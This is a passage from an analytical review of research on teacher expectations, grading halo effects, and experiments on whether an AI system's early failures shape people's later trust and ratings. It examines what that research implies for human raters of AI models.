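These studies are less informative about a rater's own first experience of a model. None controlled whether a pupil started well or badly and then tracked the teacher's opinion. They did show that a few weeks of direct experience made teachers hard to persuade. The teachers were right to resist, because the labels were false, but a rater who has watched a model fail for two weeks might resist just as firmly when a developer truthfully tells her that the fault is fixed. Sarnoff's results on beliefs that people form themselves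 also suggest this.

The order of events also seems to have mattered. If teachers received the label before they spent months with the pupils, it still affected the pupils' scores at the end, but it had no effect if the months of contact came first. Raudenbush suggests that the label works by shaping how teachers interpret a child's behavior in the first days or weeks. The lasting effect on scores doesn't necessarily mean that teachers kept their first opinion, because a teacher who corrected hers by November could already have given a child two months of extra attention.

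Raudenbush found a similar pattern across grades. When teachers had little prior contact with pupils, the effect was 0.31 in the first two grades, 0.04 in grades three to six, and 0.25 in grade seven. The rise among 12-year-olds suggests that younger children being easier to influence doesn't explain the pattern. He argues that after a couple of years in a school, a child has a reputation that the next teacher already knows, so a researcher's label has less influence. The seventh-graders had just moved to a new school, where the teachers had heard little about them. If he is right, a new label should have less effect on raters of a widely discussed model than on raters of an unknown one.

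### Small because teachers are mostly right

By this time the two sides disagreed less than their tone suggested. In *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy*, Jussim observes that critics put the effect on IQ at zero, while advocates put it at a correlation that was never consistently much above 0.2. The debate has since moved from IQ to school achievement in general, and from expectations that researchers planted to those that teachers form themselves.

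Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, reviewed 35 years of this research. They concluded that self-fulfilling prophecies occur in classrooms, but that their effects are typically small and may be more likely to fade than to build up. They also argued that teachers' expectations may predict pupils' results more because teachers judge pupils accurately than because the expectations influence those results.

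To separate accuracy from self-fulfilling prophecy, researchers record teachers' expectations early in the year and pupils' achievement late in the year, then adjust for other things that might explain the link, such as earlier test scores and motivation. In Jussim's summary, after this adjustment, an expectation one standard deviation higher usually goes with achievement about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations higher. He attributes two thirds to three quarters of the original link to accuracy and the rest to self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, if expectations in September had a correlation of 0.6 with test scores in June, accuracy would account for 0.40 to 0.45 and self-fulfilling prophecy for 0.15 to 0.20.

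Even this may overstate the self-fulfilling part, because researchers can adjust only for what they have measured. If a teacher expects more of a child because she notices that he has begun to read for pleasure, and the researchers have no record of it, her good judgment will look like influence. Small studies add to the problem. In a later chapter, also called *Teacher Expectations* (2019), Jussim lists every such study he knows of and finds a correlation of −0.71 between sample size and effect size. The simple average effect is 0.17, but it falls to 0.07 when larger studies count for more. His explanation is that small studies are hard to publish unless they find large effects.

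Jussim counts four classroom studies, including Oak School, that directly addressed whether the effects accumulate from year to year. None found accumulation, and all found at least some evidence that the effects fade.

### Powerful for some teachers

Rubie-Davies and Hattie (2025), in *The powerful impact of teacher expectations*, object that an average over all teachers combines people who behave differently. They reviewed 22 publications from three research groups that each compared two types of teacher. Elisha Babad's group compared teachers who were easily swayed by stereotypes with those who weren't. Rhona Weinstein's group compared teachers who treat high and low achievers very differently with those who treat them much the same. Christine Rubie-Davies's own group compared teachers who expect a lot of a whole class with those who expect little. The average differences between the types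 were 0.92, 0.85 and 0.87, which are large by the standards of educational research.

Those averages include differences in teachers' personalities, friendliness and classroom methods, so they don't measure how much more the pupils learned. Some of these differences are very large, such as 2.05 for how often teachers gave feedback that would help pupils learn. The results for achievement alone are smaller. In one of Rubie-Davies's early studies, with nine teachers, the difference in reading progress was 0.97. In a later one, with 31 teachers and 692 pupils, the gap in reading achievement at the end of the year was 0.36. It is unclear how much of this is due to expectations, because the teachers who expected more also explained new ideas at greater length and asked more open questions, which might have helped their pupils learn more whatever the teachers believed.

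Weinstein's results are better evidence of differences between teachers. In classrooms where pupils said the teacher treated high and low achievers very differently, the teacher's expectations predicted year-end achievement even after adjustment for earlier achievement, with effects of 0.37 in reading and 0.40 in mathematics. In the other classrooms, the effects were about zero.

The two camps therefore differ less in their figures than in how they describe them. If the expectations of a quarter of teachers had an effect of 0.4 and those of the rest had none, the average would be 0.1, close to Jussim's estimate. A quarter is also roughly the share of teachers that Babad considered highly biased. In *Pygmalion Effect*, Düsenberg and Berkessel describe a similar conclusion from a journal's 2018 special issue for the study's fiftieth anniversary. The issue's editors noted that published estimates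 ranged from 0.11 to 0.70 and that the effects depend on both the teacher and the pupil, with low achievers and children from poorer families appearing more vulnerable. If raters of AI models differ as much as teachers do, a small average bias could come from a few strongly biased raters.

### Two and a half million test scores

The best evidence on expectations teachers form for themselves comes from North Carolina, whose records Rangel and Shi also used. Every year, teachers there rated each pupil's mastery on a four-level scale before seeing the pupil's result on the state's multiple-choice test. Hill and Jones (2021), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom*, matched these ratings with about 2.5 million reading and mathematics scores from grades three to eight.

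Simply comparing teachers' expectations with pupils' scores would be misleading, because the same thing can affect both. A child who misses months of school through illness will probably get a low score, and the teacher will expect one, but the expectation didn't cause it. Hill and Jones therefore used differences in expectations that came from the teachers and had nothing to do with the child, since some teachers consistently judge pupils more favorably than others do.

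The researchers first estimated each teacher's optimism from how she had judged pupils in other years, after allowing for those pupils' earlier scores and other characteristics. They then followed the same children from grade to grade and checked whether the children scored higher in years when they happened to have a more optimistic teacher. This is an instrumental-variables method, with optimism as the "instrument". It gives a fair estimate of the effect of teachers' expectations as long as optimism affects scores only through those expectations.

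With almost no adjustments, a teacher expectation one level higher was associated with a test score 0.84 standard deviations higher. Adjusting for the previous year's score reduced this to 0.28. The full instrumental-variables estimate was 0.067, about a twelfth of the first figure. So nearly all of the original association reflected what teachers knew about their pupils, but the expectation itself still had a small but clear effect. Hill and Jones also tested whether next year's teacher appeared to affect this year's score. No such effect is possible, and their estimate was close to zero.

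In practice the effect is even smaller, because optimism rarely changes a judgment. Moving a pupil to a teacher who was one standard deviation more optimistic raised the expectation by a tenth of a level. Multiplying the two figures gives an expected gain of less than 0.01 standard deviations.

A teacher's expectations in one year made no measurable difference to a pupil's score the next year, except possibly when the pupil had the same teacher again. For this small group, the estimated effect of the earlier expectation was about 0.18, but the margin of error included zero. Hill and Jones suggest that an expectation from a year earlier is less accurate and so leaves more room for influence. The result at least hints that a teacher's earlier opinion matters most while that teacher still teaches the pupil.

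Optimistic teachers might also be kinder or better organized, and their pupils might do better for that reason rather than because of their teachers' expectations. Hill and Jones adjusted for how much each teacher usually raises test scores, which should remove much of this effect but perhaps not all.

### What carries over to rating AI models

Rosenthal proposed four ways in which a teacher's expectations might reach a pupil. The teacher may be warmer, give more useful feedback, set more demanding work, or allow more chances to respond. All four depend on a pupil who changes over the months. A finished model doesn't become more capable because a rater is warm towards it, so the Oak School result, even if taken at face value, is no reason to think that a rater's hopes will improve a model. (Ratings can affect a later version through training, but by a different route.)

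The last two ways do have a counterpart in a live conversation, where a user who expects little may set only easy tasks or give up after one poor answer.

There is less experimental evidence on whether low expectations hold pupils back. Rosenthal and Jacobson planted only favorable expectations, as did most later experiments, since few researchers would tell a teacher that a healthy child was about to fall behind. Studies of ordinary classrooms disagree about whether low expectations do more harm than high ones do good. Jussim's own research found unusually large benefits from high expectations, while several other studies found more evidence of harm.

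Jussim reports that teachers' expectations consistently predict the grades they give better than they predict standardized test scores, even after adjustment for earlier grades and achievement. This finding attracted less attention, but it is the most relevant to ratings. Because teachers decide the grades but not the test scores, he thinks the stronger link to grades is most likely due to expectation bias. He estimates that bias and self-fulfilling prophecy together often account for about half of the link between expectations and grades, while self-fulfilling prophecy accounts for a quarter to a third of the link between expectations and achievement.

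A rating of an AI model is much more like a grade than a multiple-choice test. But grades also reward effort, good behavior and homework handed in on time. North Carolina warned teachers about this in its instructions when it asked them to judge mastery alone. A teacher who expects high marks from a diligent pupil may be predicting that the pupil will keep working hard, and the grade may reward that work fairly. Comparing grades with test scores can't rule this out, because the two measure different things. To isolate the bias, a researcher has to give the same piece of work to people who expect different things of its author.

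## Do graders mark the same work differently after a good or bad start?

In at least 20 published experiments, graders marked the same piece of work after learning different things about the student who produced it. On average, graders who had learned something unfavorable gave lower marks, though in some experiments the marks did not differ. Far fewer researchers have followed graders over several pieces of work, which is the only way to find out whether an early impression wears off.

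Psychologists usually call this effect a halo, but they use the word for two different errors. A teacher who admires an essay's style may mark its argument too generously, letting one criterion affect another within the same piece of work. A teacher may also mark a pupil's November essay too generously because they admired the October one. Only this second error can make a model's bad start affect its later ratings. NVIDIA's raters scored every answer on five criteria, so they could have made the first error even when rating a model for the first time.

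### Why matching scores prove little

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920. He noticed that the scores for different qualities matched too closely in ratings of employees and army officers. Superiors who thought an officer intelligent tended to rate him highly on everything else.

The halo effect is hard to measure because good qualities really do go together. Pupils who write good history essays tend to write good literature essays, so a teacher who gives a pupil high marks for both may be right. Thorndike recognized that nobody knows how strongly the real abilities correlate, which a researcher would need to know to measure the effect.

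Random error in the marks makes this harder still. Suppose pupils' real skills in grammar and argument have a correlation of 0.6, and 70% of the variation in each set of marks reflects real skill while the rest is unrelated error. Without a halo, the marks should then have a correlation of only 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A researcher who finds 0.55 might conclude that there is no halo because 0.55 is below 0.6, even though it is well above 0.42.

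One way around the problem is to have two people grade the same work, as Dennis did with undergraduate projects in *Halo effects in grading student projects* (2007). Where two independent graders agree, their grades presumably reflect the project's quality. The remaining differences are each grader's own deviations. If a grader is more generous than her colleague about one section of a project and also about the other sections, the quality of the work can't easily explain it.

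Dennis found a substantial halo effect, even though the graders were experts and graded as they read. The effect was stronger between grades for the same section than between grades for different sections, so a single overall impression of the project could not explain all of it. More reliable graders showed less halo within a section than less reliable ones, but just as much between sections.

Some of the graders were supervisors who had regular contact with the student whose project they were grading. They could easily have formed an opinion beforehand, and an opinion that raised or lowered all of a student's grades should have made those grades more alike. But the supervisors showed no more halo than the other graders. This is some of the best evidence against a strong carry-over from earlier contact, because it comes from real grading by people who knew their students. It isn't conclusive,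 because graders who don't know the student can form an overall impression from the first few pages, which may produce as much halo as a supervisor's earlier opinion.

Supervisors can also differ from other graders without any halo. *Leniency and halo effects in marking undergraduate short research projects* gives average scores for students' written reports of 4.64 from supervisors and 5.16 from second markers. A gap like this can arise if supervisors as a group are more lenient or more severe. A halo would mean that a supervisor favored some students over others because of what she had seen them do before.

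### The same essay after a good or bad talk

When everyone grades the same work, an experiment doesn't have to account for how students' real abilities correlate. Malouff, Stein and colleagues (2014), in *Preventing halo bias in grading the work of university students*, randomly divided 159 lecturers and teaching assistants from many disciplines into three groups. One group graded a good oral presentation by a student, another graded a poor one by the same student, and the third graded no presentation. All three groups then graded the same piece of the student's written work.

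Graders who had seen the good presentation gave the written work significantly higher scores than those who had seen the poor one. With about 53 graders in each group, a difference must be at least roughly a third of a standard deviation to be significant, so the effect was not trivial. An earlier version of the experiment, limited to psychology staff, gave the same result.

The graders who saw no presentation gave scores in between, which weakly suggests both that a good start helps and that a bad start hurts. The researchers used a linear contrast, a test for whether averages rise in the expected order. With three groups, the usual version gives the middle group a weight of zero, so it compares only the averages of the other two. The middle group's average might have been close to either of them.

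A German experiment shows something similar when the first impression comes from a different school subject. It had 107 participants, 79 of them training to be teachers and the rest already teaching. Each read a description of a pupil whose work and behavior in one subject were strong, average or weak, and gave a grade from 0 to 15. They then graded the same pupil in a second subject, based on a description that was identical for everyone. This second description was deliberately mixed. For example, the pupil joined in discussions slightly more than average but concentrated less well.

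The strong and weak versions of the first description received grades 11.4 points apart, and no grade appeared in both groups. The first description's effect on the second grade was significant in both directions but much smaller. It accounted for 94% of the variation in the first grade. For the second grade, a model that combined it with the participants' experience and the sex of the pupil and the grader accounted for 16%. Most of the strong impression did not carry over, even to a description that the researchers had made hard to judge.

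A pupil who is weak in one subject is often weak in another, but participants had instructions to grade each subject separately and a description of how the pupil was doing in the second.

*Bias in grading* (Malouff and Thorsteinsson, 2016) combined 23 analyses from 20 experiments, with 1,935 graders in all. On average, graders who knew something unfavorable about a student gave lower marks than graders who did not, with an effect of *g* = 0.36. (The measure *g* is the effect size *d* with a slight correction for small samples.) If marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, this is a difference of 3.6 points. If one grader knows something unfavorable about the student and another does not, the second will give the higher mark about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

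In some of these experiments, graders were told about a student's poor earlier work, while in others they were told about the student's ethnic background, educational difficulties or physical appearance. No kind of information had a significantly larger effect than the rest, but their effects may still differ. The 23 analyses covered at least four kinds, so there were at most about six per kind on average, too few to detect anything but a big difference. The figure of 0.36 is therefore only a reasonable guess at the effect of earlier work. It may also be too high, because the average analysis had only 84 graders, and Jussim's warning about small studies applies here too.

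### One word before a film

Medical schools sometimes pass on an assessment of a trainee to the next supervisor, a practice called learner handover. *The Power of One Word to Paint a Halo or a Horn* (2023) tested how a very short handover affects ratings. Attendees at a national medical education conference in spring 2022 were randomly assigned to hear that a trainee was either "above-average" or "below-average". They then watched one of two films of the trainee with a patient, one with a female trainee and one with a male trainee.

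The average score was 15.10 out of 30 after the favorable word and 12.49 after the unfavorable one. The 2.61-point difference is an effect size of about 0.8, more than twice the average that Malouff and Thorsteinsson found. But with only about 70 participants, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.3, so the two results don't conflict.

More experienced teachers gave lower scores, so they were stricter, but the label may have influenced them just as much. It influenced them less only if the gap in scores between the two labels was smaller among experienced teachers than among new ones.

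This result is the most worrying for anyone who introduces a model to raters. The participants were professionals with an interest in assessment who watched the trainee's performance, and one word from a stranger still changed the score by almost a tenth of the scale. However, they had never met the trainee, and Raudenbush found that labels have the most effect on people who don't already know the person being labeled.

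### Graders who were not swayed

Some experiments have found no effect of earlier work. In *The influence of reputation information on the assessment of undergraduate student work* (2013), 15 academics in sport and exercise physiology each marked two final-year essays. Before the second essay, they read a positive, negative or neutral profile of the student. Neither the marks nor the written feedback differed noticeably between the profiles.

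The experiment had about five academics per profile, so its result is very weak evidence. If the true effect were 0.36, an experiment of that size would detect it less than one time in ten. Detecting it four times in five would take about 120 graders in each of two groups, more than most experiments in this field have had.

*Exploring the Influence of Anonymity and Prior-Performance on Teacher Grading Behavior* (2023), a dissertation from Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts, is harder to dismiss. It describes a randomized trial among teachers who use computer-based platforms to teach and assess mathematics. The trial varied both the student's name, using pseudonyms, and the information about the student's earlier performance. Neither had a significant effect on the teachers' grades. (Their grades did shift when they regraded their own pupils' work without the real names.)

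The reason may be that the work was in mathematics, where even a written explanation is usually right or wrong about something definite, so graders have little to interpret. But this is only a guess, because the trial didn't compare mathematics with essays. The teachers may also have paid little attention to information about pupils they would never meet.

An experiment on names gives better evidence on the role of interpretation. Bonefeld and Dickhäuser (2018), in *(Biased) Grading of Students' Performance*, asked 203 trainee teachers to count the errors in a third-grader's dictation and then grade it. The trainees gave significantly worse grades when the pupil's name suggested a migrant background, especially if the dictation was poor, but the number of errors they counted didn't depend on the name.

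So the trainees found the same errors whoever they thought had written the dictation, but their bias affected the grade they gave for those errors. Their expectation came from a stereotype rather than the pupil's earlier work, but the same could happen when people rate an AI model. A rater who dislikes a coding assistant may report the same two bugs as other raters but give the answer a 2 where they give it a 3. If so, asking her only to list the faults would remove much of the bias.

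Detailed marking instructions may not be enough to prevent bias. *A Mediocrity Trap as Symbolic Violence*, a paper presented at a conference in April 2026, reports a quasi-experiment in which detailed rubrics reduced bias only when graders did not know how the students had performed before. When graders did know, the rubrics increased the penalty for middling students. One possible explanation is that a rubric with many items requires many small decisions, and each can be biased in the same direction. If so, a checklist of a model's known faults is better for finding the faults than for deciding how much to deduct.

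### Four essays by the same student

In all these experiments, graders marked a single piece of work after forming an impression. In *Stuck in Place?*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2019) had teachers mark several pieces, to decide between two views of how a student's reputation affects grading. On one view, reputation is a temporary signal that teachers use at first and then revise as they see the student's work. On the other, it is a filter that changes how teachers perceive everything that comes later, so a student who once did badly can't escape that reputation.

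Loyalka, Chu and colleagues (2016) describe the study design in their analysis plan, *Accuracy and Updating*. They recruited 840 teachers of Chinese from 298 rural junior high schools in one province, and the published results cover 832 of them. Each teacher gave four essays a mark out of 100 each. The first essay was for practice. The other three supposedly came from one student at the teacher's own school, who wrote them over a semester.

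| Essay | What teachers learned about the student | The essay itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The same for everyone |
| 2 | In the top 25% of the school, in the bottom 25%, or nothing | Good or bad, at random |
| 3 | Nothing new | The same for everyone |
| 4 | Nothing new | The same for everyone |

The label was a short note at the top of the second essay saying that the student had scored in the top or bottom quarter of the school on a test the previous semester. The researchers really had tested many students there. They chose the good and bad essays using marks from about 200 other teachers in a pilot study. The three labels and two levels of essay quality made six groups of 136 to 145 teachers each. Since everyone marked the same third and fourth essays, any difference between the groups' marks on those essays had to come from the label or the second essay.

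The researchers expected things to get worse. They predicted that the effect of the label would grow from the second essay to the fourth, and that a bad second essay would reduce the marks for the fourth even more than for the third. (They registered these predictions in August 2016, after collecting the data in May and June, so readers have to trust that they had not yet looked at the results.)

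*Stuck in Place?* reports that reputation affected marks, and that a bad reputation affected them more than a good one. Whether a bad reputation lasted depended on the student's first essay. One bad essay was enough to make it last, but a good one allowed the student to escape it. The result gives some support to both views, with the filter applying once a teacher has seen the reputation confirmed.

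The size of the experiment gives a rough lower limit for these effects. Each label went to about 280 teachers, and each combination of label and essay to about 140. The team calculated that comparing two groups with 560 teachers in total would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.18 standard deviations, and that with 280 teachers in total, the difference would have to be 0.26. On the same assumptions, a difference between two labels had to be at least about 0.13 standard deviations to be significant, and a difference between two of the six groups at least about 0.18.

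The teachers were not necessarily reasoning badly. Suppose a teacher thinks that weak students write a bad essay 80% of the time and strong students 20% of the time, and that a label makes her 70% sure that a student is weak. By Bayes' rule, one bad essay raises this to 90%, and one good essay lowers it to 37%. So a single essay can settle her opinion or reverse it even if she interprets the evidence correctly. A teacher who isn't sure whether to trust a label should pay close attention to the first work she sees.

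This supports her opinion of the student, but not her marks for the later essays. The result also doesn't establish lock-in, because two more essays are too few to distinguish a permanent reputation from one that fades slowly.

The experiment also had two groups of teachers who received no label and saw either a good or a bad second essay. These teachers are the closest match to a rater who forms her own opinion of a model from its first output. However, the three main findings concern students with a reputation, so we can't apply them to these teachers. The findings are more relevant to a rater who has heard that a new model is weak. If she behaves like the teachers who received a label, the first output she sees will matter a great deal, and the model's developer should be reluctant to leave that output to chance.

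### Ten weeks with an imaginary pupil

An impression might well last through an afternoon of marking four essays but not through a school term. Wilson and Martinussen, in *Factors Affecting the Assessment of Student Achievement*, followed 147 trainee teachers in Canada for 10 weeks. Each kept a folder on an imaginary eighth-grader named Chris, marked Chris's language work as it arrived in seven batches, and then gave Chris a report card grade.

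The folders differed in two ways. In the first week, some trainees learned that Chris had an executive father, expensive hobbies and superior test results. Others learned that Chris had working parents and average results, and the rest learned that Chris had unemployed parents and a history of changing schools. Chris's work then improved over the term, stayed the same, or got worse. Wilson and Martinussen used every combination of these conditions, so the trainees with high and low expectations saw a similar mixture of work.

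Chris's average report card grade was 77%. Graders with high expectations gave Chris an average of 2.6 percentage points more than those with low expectations, a little over half a standard deviation, and 2.3 points more than those with middling expectations. The middling and low groups hardly differed, so a favorable first impression affected grades more than an unfavorable one here, the opposite of what Chu and colleagues found. Not all of the difference is bias, because the high group had also seen better test results, which are fair evidence of ability.

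Two pieces of work were the same for everybody, so they allow a cleaner test. One was an essay called "School Dance", which came about halfway through the list of assignments. Its marks had a correlation of 0.32 with the trainees' expectations. If each step up in expectations had the same effect, the high and low groups differed by about 1.6 marks, on an essay whose marks ranged from 15 to 24. The other was the final examination, where the correlation was −0.03, effectively zero.

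The bias may have faded by the end of the term, but the type of work explains the lack of an effect in the examination at least as well. Only 20 of the examination's 130 marks were for a written summary, and most of the rest were for grammar and comprehension questions. Wilson and Martinussen also checked the written part separately and found no effect there, which slightly favors fading, though a summary of a given text depends less on the grader's taste than an essay does. The trainees had no answer key for any of this work and varied widely in how they awarded marks, so their examination marks could easily differ at random, but the differences did not follow their expectations.

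The expectations affected grading again on the report card. The school's policy was to calculate the grade from the marks, but 126 of the 147 trainees gave a higher grade than the policy would have produced. Wilson and Martinussen think the trainees worked out the average and then adjusted it to fit their overall view of Chris. Similarly, with the dictation, the trainees had counted errors fairly but graded unfairly. This suggests that old impressions bias an overall verdict on a model, written after weeks of use, more than they bias the scores for individual outputs.

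Chris's early work had a more complicated effect. Trainees who saw Chris improve, and so had generally seen poor early work, gave "School Dance" slightly lower marks than trainees who saw Chris start well and get worse. The correlation was −0.18, with a difference of about 0.9 marks between the two groups. The first group was in almost exactly the position of a rater who has seen a model start badly. But this result is only a hint, because Wilson and Martinussen did not set out to test for this effect, the correlation is one of dozens in their data, and the improving Chris received higher marks on one of the other early assignments.

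By the end of the term, the bad start had become an advantage. The improving Chris received a report card grade about 2.5 points higher than the other two, although the work over the whole term was meant to be similar in quality. The trainees may have been swayed by the most recent work. They may also have wanted to reward progress, or thought that the grade should describe the pupil as he was in week 10, and neither would be a mistake.

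### Reputations that last for months

People who rate a colleague or teacher at the end of a year are in much the same position as the trainees filling in the report card. Two studies of professors suggest that what raters hear at the start can affect their rating months later.

*Negative reputation and biased student evaluations of teaching* (2010) studied first-year MBA students whom their school had randomly assigned to different sections of the same course. Students in one section heard unfavorable things about their professor. The bad reputation persisted even though the professor performed very well, and these students also gave worse ratings to the course materials, the grading and how much they had learned. A comparison with ratings the same professor received without the bad reputation supported the result. The bias was weaker among students who were more assertive or had higher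 emotional intelligence.

*The Biasing Impact of Positive Instructor Reputation on Student Evaluations of Teaching* (2022) found that after second-year students recommended two professors and their course to the new class, the new students' ratings were still inflated after four months of teaching.

Both results come from real courses and cover a much longer period than a typical experiment, but the students were not rating a fixed piece of work. A student who expects a bad course may prepare less, ask fewer questions and learn less, and a professor who faces a wary class may teach worse. Part of the lower rating would then be an expectancy effect, not an expectation bias. In the case of the favorable reputation, the second-year students may also have been right.

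An impression of a group may last even longer. Rangel and Shi found a link between a teacher's first class and her later judgments. Their earlier analysis covered three years, but according to Duke University, where Rangel works, the link was still there five to seven years into a teacher's career. However, no single child was in her class long enough to prove her impression wrong.

### When a poor start helps

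Nearly all of these results show *assimilation*, in which a rating moves towards the rater's earlier impression. Research on how managers rate employees has also found *contrast*, in which the rating moves away from that impression. After three weak reports, an average one can seem better than it is, and a good employee who has an ordinary month can get a worse rating than a stranger would for the same work.

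The formula for blended ratings can describe both assimilation and contrast. If w, the weight given to the output, is between 0 and 1, the result is assimilation. If w is greater than 1, the expectation has a negative weight and the result is contrast. Suppose w is 1.2 and an answer is worth 4. A rater who expects a 3 after a bad start gives it 1.2 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 4.2. A rater who expects a 6 after a good start gives it 3.6, which is 0.6 points lower.

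In *A Mediocrity Trap as Symbolic Violence*, graders may have rewarded students for doing better than expected. Researchers falsely labeled some students as underperformers, and those whose actual performance was close to the cutoff tended to receive marks that were too high. Their work was presumably better than the graders expected. A similar reaction might have helped the students in China whose good essay contradicted a bad reputation, but the finding that they could escape the reputation doesn't show that they received higher marks than they deserved.

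No simple rule predicts whether assimilation or contrast will occur. It seems plausible that a small difference between expected and actual quality produces assimilation, because the rater hardly notices it, and that a large difference produces contrast. If so, a bad early reputation would lower a model's ratings for longer if the model improved gradually than if it improved suddenly.

Contrast also makes experiments that found no bias less reassuring. Suppose half of the raters have a w of 0.8 and the other half a w of 1.2, and all of them mark an answer worth 4. After a good start that leads them to expect a 6, the first half give it 4.4 and the second half 3.6. After a bad start that leads them to expect a 3, the first half give it 3.8 and the second half 4.2. The average mark is 4.0 after either start, so a comparison of averages would find no bias even though every rater is biased.

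The bias would still show in how much the raters disagree. If their ratings typically varied by 0.5 points without any expectation, they would vary by about 0.64 after the good start and 0.54 after the bad one. Loyalka and colleagues planned to compare the spread of marks between their groups as well as the averages, though only as an exploratory analysis. A more direct method is to have each rater score outputs from some models that started well and others that started badly, with enough of each to estimate that rater's w.

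## What experiments with AI systems show about first impressions

Several research groups have shown people the same AI outputs in different orders, so that some people saw the failures early and others saw them late. If these two sets of people still view the system differently after seeing all the outputs, the order is the likely cause. Most of these researchers measured trust, either by asking people how much they trusted the system or by recording how often they accepted its advice. Trust is a prediction of what the system will do next, so it should depend on the system's past behavior, but the rating of a single output should not. A drop in trust after a bad start is therefore evidence that early behavior forms an expectation, but not that the same people would have rated identical work lower.

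The experiments from before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest because they used such limited systems. Participants checked labels on photographs, searched for a house or watched a robot arm, and none talked to anything like a current language model. But the experiments had cleaner designs than many later studies, and they started a dispute about whether early or late failures do more harm.

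### Errors that only experts could see

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, asked 111 people to review 40 photographs of insects and similar animals, each with a label that supposedly came from an AI system. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and the others started with all the wrong ones. About half of the participants had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, the study of insects, and the rest knew little about it. After every five photographs, participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

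The order made no difference to the novices. They trusted the system throughout and overestimated its accuracy, presumably because they couldn't spot most of its mistakes. Among the trained participants, the average of the eight trust ratings was much lower when the errors came first.

That average is weaker evidence than it seems. The table shows the system's record up to each point when the researchers asked about trust. Someone who trusted the system exactly as much as it deserved would have raised or lowered their trust in line with that record.

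| Labels seen | Share correct so far, correct labels first | Share correct so far, errors first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 15 | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 95% | 0% |
| 25 | 76% | 16% |
| 30 | 63% | 30% |
| 35 | 54% | 40% |
| 40 | 47.5% | 47.5% |

Over the eight occasions, this fair person would average 80% after the good start and 17% after the bad one, but would end at the same level in both cases. We should therefore expect a difference in average trust even from people without any bias.

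Participants' beliefs at the end are a better test. Trained participants who had seen the errors first gave lower estimates of the system's overall accuracy than those who had seen them last, although both groups had seen the same 40 labels. This is a primacy effect. The evidence from the final trust questionnaire is weaker. Across all participants, the difference between the two orders just missed significance (p = 0.055), and the researchers could not show that it was larger among trained participants than among novices.

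The way trust changed also points to primacy. The trained participants' trust fell a lot after the good start but hardly rose after the bad one, whereas someone who weighed early and late performance equally would have changed by about the same amount in each case. Of the 27 who saw the errors first, only eight wrote that their trust had increased, while 11 described strong distrust and five said that their trust had fallen, even though the system was getting better. One of them had noticed the improvement but thought the earlier mistakes "too scandalous" to forgive.

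Few raters will ever see a model make 21 mistakes in a row, so this experiment tested an extreme version of a bad start. For every photograph, participants also said how confident they were that the label was correct, which is nearly a rating of a single output. Nourani and colleagues asked for this to keep people attentive, and based their conclusions on trust and estimated accuracy instead. Comparing the confidence answers for the same photograph between the two orders would have answered a more useful question, whether a bad start made experts doubt labels that were right.

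A year later, some of the same researchers found that a good start has drawbacks too. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues gave 110 students a working video-recognition system and nine rules for a restaurant kitchen, such as a limit on how many days a week the staff could use pineapples. The students searched 30 cooking videos to check whether the staff followed the rules. Four rules concerned things the system recognized well, and four others things it recognized badly.

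Students who began with the system's strengths misjudged more of the rules than those who began with its weaknesses, but the second group underestimated how well the system recognized the things it was good at. Both differences were about half a standard deviation, and showing students an explanation of the system's answers did not remove either.

Nourani and colleagues think the early successes made students rely on the system too much. That is plausible, but students who saw the system's strengths first also reached the hard rules last, when they may have been tired or bored. If the researchers are right, a good start could inflate a model's ratings even if the rater is not lenient about the faults she finds, because she would check less carefully and miss others.

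### Three sessions in a week

Nearly all of these experiments lasted a single session, which is too short to show whether an impression becomes fixed. *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) is an exception, following 201 people through three sessions, two days apart. Twice in each session, participants had to find the one house out of 12 that met a list of requirements. They could search by themselves or ask an AI system for a suggestion. Within a session, the system's advice was either always right or always wrong, and the researchers used all eight possible sequences of right and wrong sessions.

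Among people who had only one good session, those who had it first reported more trust than those who had it last (p = 0.013). The researchers concluded that first impressions matter. But they compared trust averaged over the three sessions, so the objection to the insect experiment's averages applies here too. An unbiased person whose trust matched the success rate so far would report 100%, then 50%, then 33% if the good session came first, and 0%, 0%, then 33% if it came last. Her average trust would be 50 percentage points higher in the first case.

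For people who had two good sessions, a record-keeper's average would again be 50 points higher if the bad session came last rather than first. More surprisingly, Tolmeijer and colleagues found no significant difference between any of the orders. With at most 26 people in each group, they could have missed a modest one. Still, participants seem to have given the latest session more weight than a record-keeper would. Trust also fell when a bad session followed a good one, and it rose after each good session for people who had a bad session and then two good ones.

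Participants also showed no visible reluctance to submit the system's suggestions after a bad session two days earlier. They could look at a suggestion and then decide whether to submit it as their answer. In their first session with good advice, people who had already had a bad session submitted 50% and 67% of the suggestions they looked at in the two searches, while people who had good advice throughout submitted 35% and 63%. In the second good session, the figures were 53% and 72% after a bad start and 61% and 65% without one. Each percentage comes from only 14 to 20 people, and the comparison is slightly unfair because the people with a bad start had had more practice. Participants could also check a house against the requirements before submitting it, so they didn't have to rely on trust alone.

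A bad start could do more harm if it stopped people from asking for advice. Among those who had three bad sessions, the share who looked at the suggestion fell from 54% in the first search to 29% in the last. But among those whose advice improved after the first session, the share rose from 54% to 69%. Most of them tried the system again, so they could discover that it had improved.

### When the failure comes last

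An experiment with a robot had the opposite result. In *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues showed 53 people six videos of a robot arm fetching parts for a table. The robot succeeded in two videos, fetched some of the parts in two, and failed in two. One group saw the failures first, another in the middle, and another last. Participants rated the robot's competence right after each video. At the end, they played a short memory game and then rated the robot overall.

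People who saw the failures last rated the robot's overall competence at 2.01 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.93 for those who saw them first and 2.88 for those who saw them in the middle. Trust followed the same pattern, at 2.59 (last), 3.68 (first) and 3.65 (middle). This is a recency effect, with no sign that failures at the beginning did more harm than failures in the middle.

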